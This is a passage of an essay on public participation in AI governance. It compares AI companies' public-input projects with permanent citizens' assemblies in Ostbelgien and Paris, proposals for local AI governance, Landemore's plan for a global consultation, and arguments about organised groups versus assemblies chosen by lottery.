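Landemore wants a global public consultation on AI, run mainly online through the chatbots that already have hundreds of millions of users, arguing that no other format is fast enough. She calls this the "next best thing" to an assembly, so she accepts that something will be lost. Chwalisz and colleagues quote her as saying elsewhere that a group gains collective intelligence only "if you trigger the love part first", which is hard to do in a consultation of that size.

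It is uncertain how much quality deliberation loses online. Chwalisz relies on her experience with assemblies, including those that moved online during the pandemic, rather than a comparison of the same process in both formats. Siu says that deliberation makes people better informed, and she has organised hundreds of deliberative polls, but she is judging her own method. McKinney and Chwalisz cite research by Fishkin and colleagues suggesting that deliberation with much larger groups can lead people to vote more reflectively. They also accept that better technology may ease some of their concerns. Online discussion can probably teach people a good deal. Chwalisz's doubts are more plausible about trust, which online discussion may not build as well as months of meetings in person.

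Her objection to the digital format is the weakest of her four charges. Anthropic's project would have been little better if the same thousand people had voted on the same statements in a hall without talking. Giving them time, discussion and a chance to rewrite the statements would have improved it more, and all three are possible online.

Chwalisz says that hybrid assemblies, which combine the two formats, have sometimes worked when people met in person first, learned to use the software there and went online only between the main sessions. AI can also help people who are in the same room. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a citizens' assembly of 40 people deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received an AI-generated summary in their own language that a facilitator had checked.

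## Permanent public assemblies as the alternative

As an alternative to the company projects, Chwalisz proposes giving citizens' assemblies a permanent place in government. When DemocracyNext launched in 2022, she told Democracy Technologies that politicians often ignored or weakened assemblies' recommendations, and that she wanted assemblies to have "genuine power". She called the present system an "elected oligarchy" and imagined a future that might not have elections, whereas many people in her field see assemblies as a complement to elections. Some assemblies would set priorities, others would work out policies, and permanent councils would cover subjects such as health and education.

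The permanent assemblies Chwalisz helped design in Ostbelgien and Paris are much more modest. Both work alongside elected bodies, which still make the final decisions.

### Ostbelgien and Paris

Ostbelgien has about 80,000 inhabitants and a regional parliament of 25 members. In 2019 it created a Permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people chosen by lottery, which Chwalisz described on the Denizen podcast as "almost like a second chamber". Its main task is to choose the subject of a citizens' assembly each year.

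This arrangement addresses her complaint about agenda-setting, because the council can pick a subject that politicians would rather avoid. A similar council at OpenAI could have added questions that the company left out. But the council has power only over the agenda. The assembly that follows makes recommendations, which only the parliament can turn into law.

Paris went further in addressing her second complaint, that the results do not bind anyone. The city council created a permanent assembly of 100 residents in its *Délibération-cadre portant une nouvelle approche de la participation citoyenne* (Conseil de Paris, 2021). Once a year, the assembly may put a citizens' bill to a vote of the council, which is free to reject it. According to the council's rules, which the city quotes in *Création d’Assemblées citoyennes d’arrondissement* (Ville de Paris, 2025), the bill has to go through the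 deputy mayor responsible for citizen participation. A citizens' bill is a municipal resolution, which commits the city but cannot change national law.

The council has adopted two of these bills. The first, in July 2024, dealt with homelessness. Chwalisz describes its origins in the essay collection *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025). Assembly members started with 43 ideas and narrowed them to 20 measures in three workshops with politicians and civil servants. They asked what the city was already doing, which ideas they could combine and how long each would take. The full assembly approved the measures unanimously, and two members presented the bill to the council, as DemocracyNext recounts in *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law*.

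Chwalisz calls this the first time that a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. The joint drafting probably made adoption much more likely, since the officials had already agreed to the measures. It also let the officials remove ideas they disliked before the vote. If joint drafting with an AI company's staff halved the number of proposals, the company's critics would be suspicious. The Paris members at least took part in the cutting and voted on the result, whereas OpenAI's participants never saw the final proposals drawn from their answers.

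The second bill, adopted in July 2025, concerned democracy in the city. In *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (Assemblée citoyenne de Paris, 2025), the members report that they chose this subject from four proposals, held 44 hearings and agreed on 20 measures. One measure lets residents suggest questions for citywide votes. The city's executive still chooses the question, but it must explain its choice publicly. By the city's own count, the first three groups of members produced these two bills and five motions (formal requests without legal force).

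Paris also partly addresses the problems of narrow samples and unclear impact. The first members came from the electoral roll. Since then, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*, 15 of the 100 seats have gone to residents from outside the European Union and five to people aged 16 or 17, none of whom can vote in the city's elections. Members have a right to hear what the city has done about their adopted proposals, and the city promised to review the homelessness measures after a year. OpenAI also published what it did with the proposals from its survey, but it was not required to.

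The Paris assembly would probably still rank close to ordinary advice on the Democracy Levels scale, because nothing takes effect until the council agrees. In 2022 Chwalisz had suggested a much stronger model for city planning, in which a city would delegate the decisions themselves to a body chosen by lottery. She draws a more cautious conclusion from Paris, writing that the future of assemblies may lie in building them into existing institutions rather than creating parallel ones.

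The model has since begun to spread to the city's districts, with looser rules. Under the city's October 2025 framework, a district assembly needs to fill only 70% of its seats by lottery. The rest can go to volunteers or members of local bodies, who are likely to be already active in local politics. City staff, rather than an independent organiser, design the process and run the discussions.

### The case for AI localism

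Neither Ostbelgien nor Paris created its assembly to deal with AI. Stefaan Verhulst and Chwalisz connect these assemblies to AI in their paper on AI localism, published in January 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. Verhulst co-founded GovLab, a research centre in New York that keeps a database of local efforts to govern AI. The database had 153 entries when they wrote the paper.

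They see four benefits in governing AI locally. People who live with a system know things about its effects that a global forum would miss, and their values may differ from those of people elsewhere. A nearby process is easier to trust, because residents can observe and influence decisions. Local engagement can also earn a "social license", the informal consent of a community, without which even a lawful project may meet resistance. Finally, local citizens' assemblies can reach informed decisions that people accept as legitimate.

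The first benefit is the most convincing, because a hospital's patients and nurses will notice problems with an AI system that no international panel would think to ask about. The second and third are plausible, but Verhulst and Chwalisz offer little evidence for them, and residents do not always trust their town hall. The fourth is a benefit of citizens' assemblies in general, including national ones.

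They make four proposals:

- Local and regional assemblies would bring together citizens, governments and technical experts to advise a public authority or an institution such as a university. One might decide how students and teachers should use generative AI.
- Citizens' assemblies would become central to the European Commission's work on AI, either as a series of national assemblies on the same question or as assemblies for the whole EU.
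- Training programmes would teach local people about AI, its ethics and the ways of governing it.
- Local rules for data would respect a community's laws and customs but remain compatible with global standards. The inspiration is an experiment by the Serpentine, a London gallery, in the collective governance of a dataset of choral singing.

Verhulst and Chwalisz contrast these proposals with a global citizens' assembly on AI, which several groups were promoting before the summit. They object that no global public authority could enforce the assembly's recommendations. They also expect the recommendations to be vague, citing an earlier global assembly on climate. Its declaration included seven broad one-sentence statements, one of which called the Paris Agreement "humanity's best chance". They find it hard to name any concrete effect of the climate assembly beyond a worthwhile experience for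 participants.

Their second proposal, an assembly for the whole EU, doesn't fit the word "localism" very well, because it would cover hundreds of millions of people in 27 countries. But the EU, like a city and unlike the world as a whole, has a public authority that can act on the result. The argument against a global assembly is therefore mostly about the lack of such an authority, and only partly about distance.

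Belgium has already tried an assembly of this kind. A Citizens' Panel on Artificial Intelligence held its first weekend of meetings in Brussels in February 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws. Verhulst and Chwalisz cite the panel as an attempt to shape government policy, but they do not describe its recommendations or name a policy that it changed. Because they fault the climate assembly for having no visible impact, the panel, their closest precedent, should be judged by the same standard.

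### How far a public assembly can reach

A city can decide how its own schools, offices and social services use AI, but it cannot tell a foreign company what to train a model on or when to release it. Suppose an assembly in Paris concluded that chatbots should never act as companions for children. The city could keep such chatbots out of its schools, but children could still use them at home. It could also refuse to buy from a company that offered them, which might matter if many cities did the same.

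Local assemblies therefore deal mainly with the use of AI, while the projects of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly concern how the companies design their models. Both use and design need public oversight, but successful oversight of use would not resolve Chwalisz's complaints about design. Of the four proposals, only assemblies for EU policy could lead to binding rules for the developers.

The European Commission already holds citizens' panels, and critics accuse it of participation-washing too. For an online session of its 2023 panel on virtual worlds, the organisers gave participants virtual-reality goggles and had them create avatars. Critics who observed the panel thought this added nothing to the discussion and made it harder for older people to take part. They found the final recommendations very friendly to business, and argue that such panels can serve mainly to make the institution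 that holds them look democratic.

The participants may have wanted the Commission to work closely with companies, so business-friendly recommendations don't prove that anyone steered the panel. It is more troubling that the Commission convenes the panel and then decides what to do with the advice, much as OpenAI does with its surveys. Voters also have less control over the Commission than over a city council, because they cannot vote it out themselves, although the European Parliament they elect can dismiss it. A public assembly needs protection from its sponsor even when the sponsor is a public body.

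Making an assembly permanent only partly solves the problem of speed. The members who wrote the second Paris bill began in September 2024, and the council adopted it the following July. Nobody had to wait for a politician to call the assembly, but each new group of members still has to learn about its subject. Ten months is acceptable for a lasting question, such as whether schools should use AI to monitor pupils. For the release of new models, an assembly could at most set general conditions in advance and leave a regulator to apply them.

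DemocracyNext has also done less work on AI than its criticism of the companies might suggest. As of May 2026, its web page on AI governance stated that it had no active project on the subject and invited potential partners to get in touch. The page may be out of date, since its count of citizens' assemblies stops in 2021. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have tested their public-input methods on questions about AI with thousands of people, whereas the permanent assemblies in Chwalisz's best examples have dealt with other subjects.

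### Landemore's faster route

Landemore shares much of Chwalisz's distrust of the companies but would use them anyway. In 2024 she told Democracy Technologies that she felt "torn" about OpenAI's grant programme, which she had advised. She believed the people running it meant well, but said the companies were a large part of the problem and their incentives were "completely misaligned with the common good". She noted that Meta had cut its Community Forum from about 6,000 participants to 1,500 and spent a third of the money. Although she knew some of the organisers, she could not find out what had come of the recommendations. She concluded that deliberation on this scale would need public funding.

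Two years later Landemore called on the same companies to start her global consultation, because she thinks that AI may change society within a few years and that no government is moving fast enough. The consultation is the first of three tiers in her plan:

1. The companies' models would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI, showing where regions disagree.
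2. People from around the world would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would consider the main issues in more depth. A global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity. The models might also distort what people tell them, and she cites an *Economist* investigation that found the values of leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models. She replies that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead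 of discarding them.

By Chwalisz's standards, the questions in the first tier are a clear improvement on OpenAI's, because they include who should govern AI. The rest of the tier would fail those standards, because the companies would own the platform and the models that interpret the answers, and the participants would never meet. Landemore relies on the later tiers to correct these problems, but she designed the plan for a world that may have very little time. If time does run out, only the first tier will exist, and the companies' draft would matter most when nobody had checked it.

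Landemore and Chwalisz also disagree about what a global assembly can achieve. Landemore admires the climate assembly that Verhulst and Chwalisz dismiss. It brought together 100 people, including a Brazilian seamstress and an Afghan shepherd, and she says they formed real bonds even though they met online. Both accounts can be true, since participants may form bonds even if their declaration has no effect. Landemore expects a global constitution for AI to gain force slowly, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. No court would enforce it, but governments would invoke it, and those that refused to join might lose access to shared safety research or favourable deals on chips. Withholding chip deals would work only if the states that control the chips agreed to do so, so Verhulst and Chwalisz's question about enforcement remains.

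### Organised groups and chosen individuals

Henry Farrell, who cites the actors' strike as an example of democratic control over AI, developed his objection with the political scientist Hahrie Han. They argue that enthusiasm for lotteries and deliberation rests on a mistaken picture of democracy, in which separate individuals put their interests aside and reason their way to the common good. In their view, people mostly come to politics through groups such as unions, churches, parties and movements. These groups last, so their members learn to bargain with opponents they will face again. A group that loses this year accepts the result because it may win later. An assembly that meets for only a few months cannot create that kind of loyalty.

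One of their examples concerns the algorithm that decides which American patients receive a donated kidney. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families forced their way in. The groups wanted different things and took ten years to reach a compromise most could accept. They took part because the result could decide whether they or their relatives lived, not because anyone had picked them at random.

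A permanent assembly answers part of this objection. Its existence does not depend on one politician's goodwill, and it can check whether the city has kept its promises. In Paris, the opposition parties could attend every full session while the homelessness bill was taking shape. For three years after they leave, former members can keep questioning the city's executive about the council's agenda. But nearly all the members change at each rotation, and they have no organisation to pressure the council if it votes no.

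Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can add something to ordinary politics, so assemblies and organised groups could play different roles. Lotteries reach people who belong to no organisation, such as a self-employed translator losing work to AI. Organised groups can then fight for what an assembly recommends. In Ireland, campaigners and voters had to carry the assembly's proposal on same-sex marriage through a referendum. Chwalisz's vision of a future without elections is much harder to reconcile with Farrell and Han's position, because elections are one of the main reasons parties and movements form.

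### An assembly inside an AI company

Chwalisz also wants assemblies outside government. At DemocracyNext's launch, she said she hoped to change how trade unions, company boards and "the big tech companies" are run, and that this would be much easier and quicker than changing government. The pilots with Mondragon were a first step. She planned to start with two of its cooperatives in 2025, then use the lessons to spread the method through the whole federation.

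If assemblies can work inside companies, the fact that an AI company is holding one is not a sufficient objection. Chwalisz has not listed conditions for AI companies to meet, but her other work suggests what they might be. A council chosen by lottery would select the questions, as in Ostbelgien, and could ask whether to release a model. Members would have at least 40 hours to deliberate, which she regards as the minimum, and would hear evidence chosen by people independent of the company. The company's board would have to vote on the members' proposals by a fixed date and publish its reasons, which would match the arrangement in Paris. The assembly would also need the final decision on some subjects to have "genuine power".

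The company must also be unable to abolish the assembly when it becomes inconvenient. Writing the assembly into the company's own rules would help, but whoever can change those rules could remove it. A law requiring the assembly would be safer. When Chwalisz discussed Mondragon on the podcast, the host, Jenny Stefanotti, suggested that governments could require democratic bodies of this kind in companies above a certain size, or in industries whose decisions greatly affect other people. Chwalisz did not take up the suggestion.

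Deciding who should be in the lottery would also be difficult. A cooperative can draw names from its list of workers. An AI company could do the same with its staff or users, but that would leave out people who avoid its products and may still lose their jobs to them. Only public authorities have anything like a full list of those people, and only for their own territory. The company would need their help to recruit members and a law to keep the assembly in place. The result would be hard to distinguish from a public assembly.
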